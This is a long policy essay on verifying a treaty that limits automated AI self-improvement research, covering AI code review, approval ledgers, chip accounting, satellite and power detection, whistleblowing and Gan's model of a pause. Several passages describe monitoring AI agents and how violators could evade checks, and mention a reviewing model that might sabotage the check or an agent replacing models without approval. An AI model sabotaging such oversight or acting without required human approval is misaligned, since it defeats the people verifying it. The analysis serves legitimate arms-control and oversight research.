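Software could check a laboratory's code so that no outsider would need to read it. In Scher's version, an AI model screens all production and research code at a declared laboratory, and perhaps also its experiment logs and research documents. Whenever an engineer or agent submits a change, the model checks it against the treaty's rules. If it finds nothing, no information leaves the laboratory. Otherwise the inspectors, who never see the code, receive a short finding, for example that a file implements a new training algorithm, and ask the laboratory to explain.

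Laboratories already use similar tools, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, to look for bugs and security flaws. Someone would have to adapt them to look for treaty violations, which is harder in some ways. Inspectors would need proof that the review had run on every change, using the agreed model. That model would also have to resist attempts to trick it and have no tendency to sabotage the check.

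The Hugging Face investigation gives reason to doubt the quality of AI review. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that his analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Their task was harder than reviewing a single code change, because they had to work out what hundreds of cooperating agents had been trying to do, but more would depend on the accuracy of a review under a treaty.

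False alarms would probably cause the most friction. If a laboratory made 5,000 code changes a day and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 50 false findings to investigate every day. An error rate of 0.1% would leave five, which is manageable but still far more than the number of real violations.

Both sides would also have to trust the reviewing model. The best models come from the companies under inspection, and a Chinese laboratory would probably not let a Claude model read its code, nor would Anthropic let a Chinese model read its own. One solution might be an open-weight model, which each government could examine and run for itself, though it would be somewhat weaker. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI would be very useful for verification but say this depends on the technology developing favourably.

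Judging whether an algorithm is new requires expertise. A rule about human decisions is easier for software to check, because the software can look for any code that lets a training job start, or a new model take over, without a request to the approval system. A reviewer could often spot this in a few lines of code.

### Research plans and approval records

Laboratories would register a research plan with inspectors before starting each project, and the inspectors could then compare the code with the plan. American researchers already submit plans for review before experiments on people and clinical trials. Those reviews are slow, but Scher thinks software could screen AI research plans much faster. He sees preventing accidental violations as the main benefit. Registration would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, because a violation would mean that either the inspectors had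 misjudged the plan or the laboratory had gone around them.

A research plan describes what a laboratory intends to do, but nobody can say with much confidence where research will lead. Instead of predicting results, a plan filed under a red line on self-improvement could name who is responsible, the most chips the project may use, and which steps software may take by itself. Laboratories would need to register projects rather than individual experiments, because the paperwork for every experiment would stop the research.

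Inspectors can use records to check past activity. Scher proposes that laboratories keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hand over selected items on request. The Chemical Weapons Convention works in roughly this way, with states declaring relevant activities and letting inspectors see a facility's records. Scher thinks record checks would be easier to accept than a resident auditor but would provide weaker evidence.

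A cryptographically signed ledger lets inspectors detect whether a laboratory has edited its records before they ask for them. Each entry records one event, such as an engineer approving a training job at a certain time, and includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry would change its fingerprint, so every later fingerprint would have to change too. The laboratory sends inspectors only the latest fingerprint each day, which reveals nothing about its research. If it later changed an old entry, its ledger would no longer match the fingerprints the inspectors hold. Software developers have used similar chains of fingerprints for years to track changes to code, but there is not yet an outside body to hold the laboratories' fingerprints.

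The ledger can show that nobody altered an entry later, but the entry may have been false when it was written. Inspectors can test for this by comparing logs that different software produces automatically, which record every training job, the model running each research agent, and approvals. Every change of research model should match an earlier approval. A missing approval is a violation, and inspectors can find it without judging how capable the model is or whether a method is new. This may be the best check available for a rule about human decisions, because a government would struggle to dispute the finding.

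An approval does not show whether the person who gave it thought about the step. Scher suggests asking five or more employees from different divisions to certify regularly that no forbidden research is under way. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a model for this, since it requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks such statements would achieve little against a highly competent cheat, but they would at least give several people a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

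Some of Scher's other proposals are much more intrusive for researchers, such as monitoring software on their work devices, overseen by inspectors, and secure offices where phones are banned. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression, surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Authoritarian states are likely to want to watch their scientists more closely anyway, and a treaty would give them an excuse.

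This red line probably doesn't require watching people so closely. An approval ledger covers only a handful of steps in a researcher's day. Agents now do much of the work the rule covers, and monitoring them closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Inspectors who know everything the agents did and which steps a person approved would learn little more from reading that person's email.

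### Accounting for the chips

A laboratory could keep accurate records of most of its work and leave something out. To detect an omission, inspectors need evidence that doesn't come from the laboratory's own records, and the computers can provide some.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how rival states could check each other's data centres. The team, mostly at RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. At a declared site, inspectors would confirm that models came from the training the laboratory described and have the properties the rules require, and that the declared work accounts for all the chips' time.

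Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use hardware:

- **Features built into the chips.** Some chips can already refuse to start unapproved software or shield data while they process it. Extended versions could log what a chip does for confidential analysis. This could eventually give the most precise evidence, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.
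- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing chips, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
- **Analogue sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments would estimate how much computing a site did in total. Inspectors would check that the declared jobs were genuine and add up to that total.

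The national security objection is strongest for these layers. China would have good reason to distrust a reporting feature in a chip designed in California, and any government would worry that a network tap could copy military work from the same data centre. Baker and colleagues propose having both sides vet the devices, limiting what the devices can reveal, and monitoring only large-scale computing. If a device could also switch chips off, several parties would have to agree before anyone used that function. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on the devices being secure, which researchers had not yet achieved.

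Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin without any new technology, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Each site would then keep a register of its computing jobs, and would have to show that the chip-hours left over after those jobs were too few for a violation.

The size of the leftover depends on how exact the accounting is. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 97% of their time. The unexplained 3% comes to

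10,000 chips × 720 hours × 0.03 = 216,000 chip-hours a month.

At 35% utilisation, the leftover compute is about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP a month. Matching the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would take thirteen months of it, so monthly checks could find nothing wrong while a large run slowly accumulated. One month's leftover could also support about 270 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, and half of the innovations that Barnett studied took less than 10²¹ FLOP. Chip accounting is therefore much better at ruling out a large successor model than at ruling out the research that leads to one.

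Inspectors would confirm that a declared job was genuine by re-running parts of it. During training, a laboratory regularly saves the current state of the model, known as a checkpoint. Inspectors pick a checkpoint at random, take the declared code and data for the next stretch, and see whether they arrive at the following checkpoint. If the laboratory has falsified 5% of the stretches and inspectors re-run 60, the chance that they hit at least one false stretch is

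1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Testing 60 stretches of a 10,000-stretch run repeats only 0.6% of the computing and is likely to expose widespread falsification. But if the laboratory has falsified only one stretch in a thousand, the same 60 tests have a 6% chance of finding it.

Re-running a laboratory's code needs a cluster that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Large clusters also give slightly different results each time, which makes it harder to compare the re-run with the original, especially for model outputs. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation, and want better tests for data and code designed to deceive the check.

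Inspectors may prefer not to examine the code. Training and inference leave different physical traces, because training keeps large groups of chips exchanging data constantly while inference needs much less traffic between them. Scher suggests software that classifies each job by its power draw, its memory use and the organisation running it. Cloud companies already offer something similar to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors would learn what kind of job the chips were doing but nothing about its content. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone would be reliable against a determined state. They think the method could work if inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what each kind of job looks like on that site.

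A more robust idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger data flow needed to train one model across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment. One group of 128 H100s would take about 260 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the restriction would seriously delay training a successor. It would not stop an agent from running small experiments within its own group.

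Most of this hardware was not ready when these researchers wrote. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected the chip and sensor layers to be open to circumvention until much more research was done. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a promising device, a tamper-proof processor attached to each AI chip, would take less than two years to design and test. In June 2026, Scher still listed chip monitoring among the methods that first need significant research, but called interviews and staff attestations straightforward.

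### What the chips were working on

Some checks examine the content of the work on monitored chips. The one Scher prefers is a review of every large training run for new methods. The laboratory submits its code, and software checks that every algorithm in it was known before the agreement or is irrelevant to frontier AI. A covert project might find a good idea on its own small cluster, but many advances give their full benefit only at scale, and nearly all large clusters would be under inspection. The check works only if the project has no large cluster of its own.

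To judge whether a method is new, reviewers would need an agreed catalogue of known methods, and engineers constantly make small changes that would count as new on a strict reading. A rule about human decisions allows new methods, so reviewers would have to compare the recipe in the code with the one a person approved. This comparison is simpler, and software can make it exactly.

Inspectors would need to check training data separately, because better data can improve a model even if the algorithm stays the same, as when a system trains on practice problems it wrote itself. Scher points to methods that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 for verifying which data produced a model, though they need more research before inspectors could use them. Inspectors could then look for AI-written text or enforce a limit on it. Companies already filter their data to remove illegal images, but outsiders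 don't usually verify this. A lot of legitimate training uses AI-written data, so finding some wouldn't prove a violation unless the treaty set a limit.

Training checks miss an agent that only thinks and writes code, so Scher proposes monitoring inference as well. Software would scan the models' instructions, tool use and answers, and flag forbidden research. Inspectors would receive the flags but not the conversations. AI companies already run similar software to catch prohibited uses, and adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the software covered every model on every chip would be much harder. Running a model takes few chips, so even a small gap in coverage could be enough to hide forbidden research.

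In an AI laboratory, nearly all conversations are about AI research, so a classifier looking for that subject would flag almost everything. It would instead have to look for a lack of human involvement, such as an agent that has planned and launched experiments for two days without a human message. In ordinary commercial data centres the subject is a useful signal, but the software would have to read the conversations of hospitals, law firms and private users. Many of them would object to a treaty body's software doing this, even if no inspector ever saw the text.

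Developers could also train models to refuse to break the agreement, so that an agent would stop and ask before starting an unapproved run. Scher and Thiergart thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work. It might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, because it amounts to solving the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

### One training loop, check by check

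Suppose a treaty requires a person's decision before a new model takes over a laboratory's research, and before any chain of linked training jobs passes 10²² FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval at that level. At 6 pm on Monday, an engineer at a declared laboratory approves one night of a training loop like the one the Beijing clause might forbid. An agent tests 40 changes to the training recipe on 128 H100s and finishes at 6 am.

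She has forgotten that her script puts the best new model in charge of the research each morning and starts again each evening. She goes on holiday on Tuesday. At 35% utilisation, the loop uses about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a night, so it passes 10²² FLOP at around eight on Saturday evening. By then five successive models have taken over the research without anyone's approval.

| Check | What inspectors would learn | Would it catch the loop? |
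|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | The project tests training recipes overnight | Only if the plan mentioned the change of model |
| Automated code review | A script replaces the research model without asking for approval | Probably, before the first night |
| Approval records | One approval and five changes of model | Yes, from Tuesday morning |
| Resident auditor | Whatever the auditor reads or hears | Perhaps, if someone mentions it |
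| Physical traces | 128 chips train something every night | No, because legal training looks the same |
| Chip accounting and re-running | The laboratory's log of the jobs is accurate | No |
| Review of large training runs | A recipe that no person approved | On Saturday at the earliest |
| Inference monitoring | An agent has worked for days without a human message | Probably, by Wednesday |
| Capability tests | The latest model is better than expected | Possibly, weeks later |

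The checks that work best here need the least new technology. Approval records reveal the loop within hours if the inspectors' software compares the lists every day. If inspectors asked for the records only once a year, the loop might run undetected for months. Code review is less reliable than approval records for detecting the loop, but it is the only check likely to prevent the violation.

The expensive hardware checks add nothing in this case, because the laboratory has nothing to hide. They are meant to make the records trustworthy when it does. If the laboratory wanted the loop to continue, it could leave it out of the log. The loop uses 1,536 chip-hours a night, or 0.64% of what a data centre with 10,000 chips can do in a day, so it would not stand out if 3% of chip use could go unexplained. Accounting for chips could still show that the laboratory was not hiding a frontier training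 run, but to find a loop this small, inspectors would depend on an insider reporting it.

If the agent had rewritten its own scaffold instead of training new models, the physical traces would show only ordinary inference, and there would be no training run to review. Code review and inference monitoring could still work. The approval ledger would also work if the treaty required a decision on edits to an agent's scaffold.

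The laboratory might cite trade secrets and refuse to give inspectors the engineer's script and the log of the five models. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume something is wrong when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Inspectors could then act without proving what the loop had produced. In fairness to the laboratory, the treaty would also have to let it answer without revealing its trade secrets, for example by having the agreed software read the script and report only whether it contains a request for approval.

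## Finding undeclared projects

Approval records can expose a forbidden overnight loop at a declared site, but not at an undeclared one. To find undeclared sites, inspectors and intelligence services have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as chip orders, electricity bills, payments, publications and staff who talk.

### Three violators and their traces

Scher compiled his catalogue of checks with three kinds of violator in mind. A state might run a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, with its own data centres and very good security. An established, generally law-abiding company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might hide part of its work. A lone academic or a small, poorly funded group might continue the prohibited work, perhaps out of conviction.

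| Trace | Secret state programme | Known company hiding some work | Small group or lone academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thousands, from front companies or the state's existing stock | A gap between the chips it owns and the work it declares | Eight or so, or a short rental |
| Electricity | About 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips | Hard to separate from its declared use | About 10 kilowatts, like a few electric ovens |
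| Money | Hidden in a defence budget | Invoices, payroll and audited accounts | About $250,000 to buy eight H100s, far less to rent them |
| People | Scientists who drop out of sight, plus builders and guards | Colleagues, lawyers and former employees | A few friends, or nobody else |
| Publications | Few or none | Products that improve more than its declared research explains | Possibly papers or code posted online |

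A state programme leaves the largest physical traces, but the state also controls the police, the power company and often the press. A company has no such protection, and it usually has to show a forbidden model to customers to earn money from it. Scher expects small groups to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. Some of them might publish their results for ideological reasons, so he suggests monitoring public research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with scientific literature.

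A halt in publication can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This clue would be less useful in AI because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator may not need a single large building.

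Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain why new chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. The hidden stock could then no longer grow, so the search for hidden chips would matter mainly at the start of an agreement.

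Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the 3.36 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Ordinary businesses probably own most of those, but the total is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

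An inspector can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified data centres holding only 15% of the 20.2 million, though it was looking for just the largest sites.

Chip smuggling shows how uncertain a count becomes when people try to evade it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which is roughly a third of China's computing power and about 3% of the world's.

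Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which agree reasonably well given how little is known about either side of the trade.

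The first method requires an estimate of how often smuggling is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumed a median rate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

The individual cases are more useful to a future inspector. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and the allegations are unproven. But comparing two lists was enough to reveal it, and a treaty body could do that routinely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar mismatch between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

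Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but Beijing may know where they are. If China joined an agreement and declared them, they would stop being a verification problem, though a state that planned to cheat would hold some back.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China started diverting chips competently a year before a deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This 80% confidence range, quoted in a comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that Washington carries out the group's policies well. Of 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000. In the post, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

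Chips could also report their own location. In one design that Scher and Thiergart discuss, a chip answers signed messages from servers around the world, and the servers time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone cheating could delay a reply but could not make it arrive faster than light allows. However, anyone who extracts the chip's secret signing key can answer from another computer. The method also needs new chips or an added processor, so it would do little about the millions of chips already in use.

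### Looking for buildings and electricity

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in about 2,000 square metres, with rows of cooling towers or large chillers outside, which is unusual for a building of that size. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

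An operator with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. An installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The evidence for a detection cut-off near 10 megawatts comes largely from one open-source classifier. It found every larger data centre in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

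Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre usually draws a high, steady load day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. A power company would notice a 10-megawatt load, but would have to distinguish the data centre from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has identified 137 such mines). At 100 kilowatts, the site is one of millions of mid-sized customers. A foreign power company would also have to hand over its records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

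These figures apply to operators who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if operators actively hid their sites, nobody could rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

A site with 10,000 chips could complete a final training run like DeepSeek-V3's in 12 days, and one with 1,000 chips could do it in about four months. Satellites would probably miss the smaller site, so a hidden project could train a fairly strong new base model there.

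Outside analysts have found large military sites this way. In July 2021 one of them publicly identified a field of missile silos under construction near Hami in western China, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. But Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* notes speculation that Beijing wanted the silos to be seen, so the discovery may not show how well satellites find things a state is determined to hide.

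Baker and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as investigating the suppliers of specialised data centre components or checking declared sites for hidden rooms. Inspectors could also compare infrared images with the list of declared sites and visit any sites that aren't on it.

Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge in verifying limits on AI research. A covert project could use one both to test ideas and to run AI systems that think up new ones. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world, and a cluster that size may be enough for many experiments. He did not study the question in detail, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figures give no reason to expect a better answer, since the physical signs are already gone in clusters ten times that size.

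Finding the eight chips might not reveal a violation, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a 16-chip allowance. The owner would be breaking the rules only by doing forbidden research on them. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards, which a small group might use, out of their analysis.

### People who report

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Both depend on people and need little new technology. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowing can work even when a project spreads its computing across many small sites, where satellites are of little use.

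The closest model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant can stay anonymous, is legally protected from retaliation, and receives 10–30% of the money the regulator collects.

Rewards paid from fines would suit companies that hide part of their work, because a regulator can fine them. A secret state programme pays no fine, so a treaty body would need its own fund to reward anyone who exposed one. Whistleblowers would also need somewhere safe to go, and Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to them and their families. Reporting channels would have to work for people whose government reads their messages, which is much harder than setting up a web form.

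How likely a secret is to leak depends heavily on how many people know it. If each of *n* people has the same yearly chance *p* of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report within a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, a team of 200 has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and a team of five has a 5% chance. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and it would surely differ between countries, so the table also gives results for 0.1%.

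| People who know | If each has a 1% chance per year | If each has a 0.1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

The simple calculation assumes that people on a secret project decide independently whether to report it, which is a strong assumption because they share an employer and a security service. Suppose there is an even chance that the project has screened and frightened its staff so well that nobody will ever report, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting in a given year. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance that a team of 200 leaks within a year falls from 87% to 49%. For a team of five, it barely changes. Shared loyalty or fear therefore reduces the chance of a leak most in large teams, where the simple calculation is most reassuring.

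A project can also employ far more people than know its purpose. The Manhattan Project had well over 100,000 workers, most of whom did not know what they were making. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs did leak the secret, but to the Soviet Union and not to the public.

Automated research reduces *n*, the number of people who could leak. If agents replaced 195 of the 200 people, the yearly chance of exposure would drop from 87% to 5%, and the chance of a leak would take almost 14 years to reach 50%. Scher notes that AI systems are also much harder to detect than human researchers, whom a government could watch or interview.

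An AI agent could in principle report its operator or refuse to continue, but a project running an open model could train that tendency away. A large site would still need builders, electricians and guards, who could also report it. However, they might know only that they work at a data centre, which isn't suspicious unless someone tells them that it should be on a list of declared sites.

### Intelligence, interviews and stings

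Intelligence agencies can watch people and organisations that already look risky, or search for ones they don't yet suspect. Watching known targets is much easier. An agency might intercept messages, recruit someone close to a researcher, or follow payments that suggest hiring or chip rentals. A company that rents chips through a shell company, for example, leaves a contract, a bank transfer and an account with the cloud provider. Agencies would have to search for unknown projects with the methods they have used to look for secret weapons programmes, but with fewer physical clues.

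From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow let each side use its own satellites and sensors to check the other, and barred both from interfering. An AI agreement could include the same terms and also ban disguising data centres.

The record of finding covert nuclear programmes is somewhat encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calculates that about 0.11 were discovered per year between 1991 and 2024, or one every nine years. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes started before 1991, the rate is about 0.06. The paper also cites IAEA assessments that put the probability of detection at around 90%. These numbers are limited evidence about AI, since a bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants. The discovery rate also leaves out any programme that nobody found.

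Intelligence can also produce false alarms. American and British agencies were confident in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. An agency that is right may still be unable to convince other governments without revealing its source.

Inspectors can use interviews to follow up a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they are already allowed to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher proposes interviewing researchers with the relevant skills about what they have done since the rules took effect. Their home government would oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This oversight would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but a scientist on a secret state programme is unlikely to confess in front of an official from that state. A private interview outside the country would be more useful, if the scientist's family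 could leave too.

Better lie detection would make interviews more informative, and Scher suggests funding research on it. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, ten of whom were violators, with a test that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. They would flag about eight violators and 999 innocent researchers. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but the agreement would soon lose scientists' support if inspectors investigated a thousand innocent people.

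In a sting, police would pose as recruiters for a covert project, or as customers who want to rent chips without being questioned. This could catch small groups and dishonest chip owners, and would make others wary of genuine offers. A state programme recruits from its own institutions, so it would rarely need to respond to such an approach.

### Inspections at short notice

Once a site is under suspicion, inspectors need permission to enter it. Scher proposes international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, approved by a judge the host country has accepted. Research usually leaves notes and experiment logs, so a search could turn up evidence even if the chips were running permitted work at the time.

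The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and it can negotiate limits on what they see, such as covering unrelated equipment. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably in part because a government that accuses another and finds nothing would be embarrassed and might face an inspection in return.

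Short-notice inspections for AI would work best at large sites, because nobody can dismantle and hide 10,000 chips and their cooling plant in 12 hours. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so two people with a van could remove it before inspectors arrived, and wiping the files would take minutes. Chips leave no residue like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can find on walls long after equipment has gone, though the building's electricity records might still show a steady 10-kilowatt draw.

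Even if challenge inspectors could go anywhere, they would still need information about which building to inspect. For a small cluster, the only likely source is an informant.

### What criminal penalties would do

Governments can also reduce the number of undeclared projects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make some kinds of AI research illegal, possibly with prison sentences. Researchers would face arrest and disgrace, and investors would withdraw their money. Scher informally guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

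If 10,000 people can advance the frontier today, the remaining effort would be equivalent to 100 to 1,000 of them. Scientists in secret state programmes would be more likely than others to carry on, because they have little to fear from a law that their own state enforces and may have more to fear from refusing. To counter this, Scher wants leaders to declare publicly that taking part is a serious offence even under orders. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. A leader running a covert project would find it hard to give such an order, because it invites staff to expose the project.

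Automation makes penalties, as well as leaks, less effective against undeclared projects. If penalties cut the number of researchers to 10% but those who remained each used agents to do ten times as much, total research would stay the same, as long as they had enough chips.

The guess also assumes a halt to frontier research. If a rule only required human approval at certain steps, far fewer people would leave the field, and a violator could work openly on permitted projects while doing the forbidden work in secret.

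Heavy penalties can also discourage reporting, since a team member who comes forward is confessing to a crime. Competition authorities deal with this by offering immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others. An AI law could do the same. This might work particularly well against a group of five, because its members have careers to lose and no government to protect them, and inspectors have little chance of finding them any other way.

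## Whether an agreement can hold when checks are incomplete

Inspectors would probably never find five discreet people with eight chips. Opponents of a red line on self-improvement can therefore argue that inspectors cannot see small violations, that some small violations are dangerous, and that no state will accept or keep a rule if it cannot check that its rivals are keeping it too. If all of this is true, the red line would restrain only honest people.

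### Testing the argument

Small violations are nearly invisible. Scher and colleagues concede in the commentary on their draft treaty that work on a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. But even a low chance of detection adds up over time. If a small team has a 5% chance of exposure each year, it has about a 23% chance of being exposed within five years. A group that wants to make much use of its discovery also has to rent more chips, sell something or publish, and each of these makes it easier to find.

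How dangerous an undetected violation would be depends on whether chips limit automated research, which is still disputed. If they do, a hidden group cannot get very far. The MIT estimate of algorithmic progress at small scale was about 1.5-fold a year, or 7.6-fold over five years, which would make eight H100s as useful as about 60 are today. A group of five would probably do worse, since the estimate reflects the work of a whole field. But if automated researchers can make up for missing chips, the group might improve its system quickly, and inspectors would have no way to stop it.

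A state could also run many small violations at once. A thousand groups with eight chips each would have 8,000 chips, and every group would stay below the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty. They could not easily train one large model together, but they could divide up the search for better methods and email each other the results. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters to avoid the limit. Someone would still have to detect the violation, but with a thousand groups, many more people could reveal it.

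States have accepted rules they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and 189 states have joined it. But governments accept such a rule more easily when they don't much want what it forbids. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, whereas it regards leadership in AI as a national priority.

States may also object to being checked. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who can confirm that a laboratory follows the rules may also learn how to copy its work. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful and think good verification methods could encourage governments to negotiate, as has happened before.

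### Noticing a violation and answering it

A rule can deter cheating even if inspectors sometimes miss it, provided that violators have enough to lose if caught. The other side must notice the violation and respond within the breakout time, and the response must take away what the violator hoped to gain.

Inspectors warned about North Korea's nuclear program thirteen years before its first weapon test, but other governments never found a response that was both strong enough and acceptable to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection of the country's undeclared plutonium production. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed the decision. It left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions.

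In AI, the most obvious response to a violation is to restart one's own development. This threat is awkward because carrying it out would resume the race that the agreement was supposed to stop. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when the threat is believable and how long it can hold an agreement together.

### Gan's model of a pause

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months and to continue safety research. Either could secretly keep making its AI more capable.

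In the model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas. There is less to pick up as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the rest of the gap through its own research.

The pause freezes the models, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that started later would have more of it. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if its programme began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in and 5.7 months if it began two years in. The gap between the countries' models would look the same, but the leader would have less and less time to respond.

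Gan then gives each government a score for every outcome. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, and a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time is worth 3.2. An open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. A government that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, so both end up in the race. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

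(1 − *q*) × 3.2 + *q* × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 32%.

That chance depends on how many findings inspectors produce per month on average, *m*, and on the length of the response window, *w*. If findings arrive at random, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, the countries need

*m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*.

As the window shrinks, the two governments need more monitoring. Each country loses 27 units of value for each unit of *m*, the number of findings per month. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 units more than racing, neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two governments would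 lose more from the monitoring than they gain from the agreement.

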